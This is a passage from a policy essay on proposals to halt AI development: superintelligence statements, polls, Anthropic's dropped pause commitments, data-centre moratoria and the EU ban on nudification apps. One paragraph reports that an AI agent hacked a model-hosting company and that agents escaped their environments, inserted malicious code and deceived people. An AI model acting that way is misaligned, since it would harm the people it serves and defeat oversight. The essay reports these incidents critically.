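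In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than a six-month pause and published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially every mental task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The prohibition would spare models well beyond GPT-4, which the 2023 letter would have stopped, but it had no end date and, like Heyns's moratorium on lethal robots, would last as long as people disagreed.

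The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. Over 50,000 people signed within weeks, and the total has since passed 134,000. The statement did not define which research would lead to superintelligence, so a government that agreed with it would still have needed a limit like the compute ceiling in the draft treaty.

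The institute also published a poll of Americans. According to a reader's comment under plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, and 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. In Zhang and Dafoe's earlier survey, only 27 per cent had opposed developing high-level machine intelligence. That survey did not offer the option of waiting for proof of safety, which is easy to support, so the two figures don't show that opposition more than doubled. The reported result also doesn't show what respondents would give up for such a delay. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the forecast that voters would find the whole idea absurd.

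By 2026 officials could point to events as well as forecasts. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That autumn the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, cited cases from the summer in which AI agents had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. By November AI companies faced lawsuits over loss of control, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

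Governments responded to these events with more oversight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU backed a plan by Finland and Norway, with 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. But Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". His view matters more to any halt than those of the 22 governments, because most leading developers are American.

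The Center for AI Safety organised another statement in November 2026, this time against a single company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They include Bill McKibben, who had wanted AGI research to stop, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. But Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that they also include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

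McKibben and an accelerationist could sign the same text because it doesn't ask anyone to stop. It resembles the January 2015 letter in that respect, though its tone is very different. It also fits James Q. Wilson's observation that people who fight a concentrated interest try to personify the evil in a company. A named company is easier to campaign against than a worldwide race, but if Anthropic alone gave up, its rivals would carry on.

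### The rising price of a halt

As a halt became easier to discuss, it also became much more expensive. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The amount raised was nearly as much as private investors had put into all the world's AI companies in 2022.

A general halt became easier to propose even as this growth made it more expensive, so expense alone does not explain why the idea was off the agenda before 2023. Expense may still have discouraged proposals, but the progress that made AI valuable also made it frightening, and fear may have grown faster than the reluctance to give up the profits. Most of the people who signed the statements also had little to lose from a halt. Expense better explains why no government has adopted one.

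A promise to pause can become harder to keep, as it did for Anthropic. In 2023 the company committed to pausing the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its newer risk reports are meant to cover both how dangerous a model is and how much it adds to the danger from competitors' models. A company that reasons this way can continue with a dangerous model because its rivals have dangerous models too.

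Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) argues that the company's reckless ambitions don't match its safety branding. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports on an earlier dispute, in which a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The company responded that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and cited its scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development. Both sides can be right, since a policy can become weaker and still be stricter than competitors' policies.

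The decision resembles IBM's return to face matching, since each company had made a promise when it was easy to keep. But it also fits Grace's game, in which a player who expects the other to build gains little by holding back alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that the whole industry must slow down. He wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Antitrust law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies that wanted to pause together might first need a government's permission.

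### Data centres and their neighbours

American governments have stopped some AI infrastructure, though mostly for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits for data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide moratorium, which covers new projects that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity. She imposed it for up to a year because of concerns about the environment and the power grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

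Local governments had acted first. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new construction. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures by 4 November and favoured tighter controls in 46. A week later Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers", although nobody had applied to build one there. Officials in these cities worried about electricity, water and noise.

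These limits meet nearly all the conditions in the usual explanation. Residents know who will live next to the building and whose electricity bill may rise. Cities already decide what people may build and where, so nobody needs a new institution or a theory of AI risk. Megawatts are easy to measure. A council that refuses a data centre gives up tax revenue and some jobs, but its residents can keep using every AI product because the computers will be somewhere else. Councils hesitated when the sacrifice looked larger or the need less clear. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6 to 6 vote, and the council then passed a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5.

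States have been more cautious. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) counts 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict data centres. Maine's legislators approved a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. In October, a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide pause.

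A few politicians do connect these limits to AI itself. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. If enough places refused new data centres, training the largest models would become slower and more expensive. Planning law might then slow AI development generally, even though no legislature had voted to do so.

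The existing limits fall far short of a general halt. By the draft treaty's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 16,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in a week. They would draw roughly 20 to 25 megawatts, including their servers and cooling, which is less than half of what New York's moratorium allows. Developers can also build in another state or country, and the moratorium does not close data centres already running.

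Neighbours' complaints are also ones that a developer can remedy. Hochul's order came with other measures, including a requirement that developers help pay for grid upgrades. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, reports that a law with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to the governor in early December. A company that supplies its own power and limits noise can satisfy such rules and still train any model it likes. Anti-discrimination law had the same weakness as a way to ban face recognition, because developers could comply by improving their software.

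Local bans might make a later halt harder. Barnett wants governments to keep AI chips in a small number of large data centres, where inspectors can find them. A limit that applies only to large projects gives developers a reason to build several smaller ones, and refusals in America give them a reason to build abroad. Nobody has shown that this is happening on a scale that matters, but because of this risk, blocking a data centre may not always help supporters of a general halt.

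### The ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to worldwide outrage earlier that year, after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced such images.

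In March 2026, members of the European Parliament added a ban on nudification tools to a package of changes to the AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators agreed on it in May. The regulation took effect in July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*, and companies had until December to comply. The process took about nine months from the March amendment to the compliance deadline, whereas the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons, after years of talks, ended without even a promise to negotiate a binding treaty.

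The ban on nudification apps had every feature in the usual explanation. European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes the negotiator Michael McNamara describing the victims as "real people, overwhelmingly women". Legislators only had to extend the AI Act's existing list of prohibited practices, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records. Few respectable companies depended on selling fake nudes, and none wanted to defend the practice in public.

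The drafters also covered general-purpose products without banning them. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that the ban applies to systems whose purpose is to make such images and to systems that companies sell without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. The maker of an ordinary image generator can therefore comply by adding safeguards, but a developer can't comply with a general halt by making the next model safer in one respect.

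The package that contained the ban allows an unusually direct comparison, because the same legislators dealt with one harmful use of AI and the wider industry in a single law. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the package as part of a campaign to make Europe more competitive. The package postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Legislators were trying to reduce the burden on AI companies, but they still banned a product that had humiliated people their voters could name. Nobody had proposed a general halt as part of the package, so its adoption doesn't show how legislators would have voted on one.
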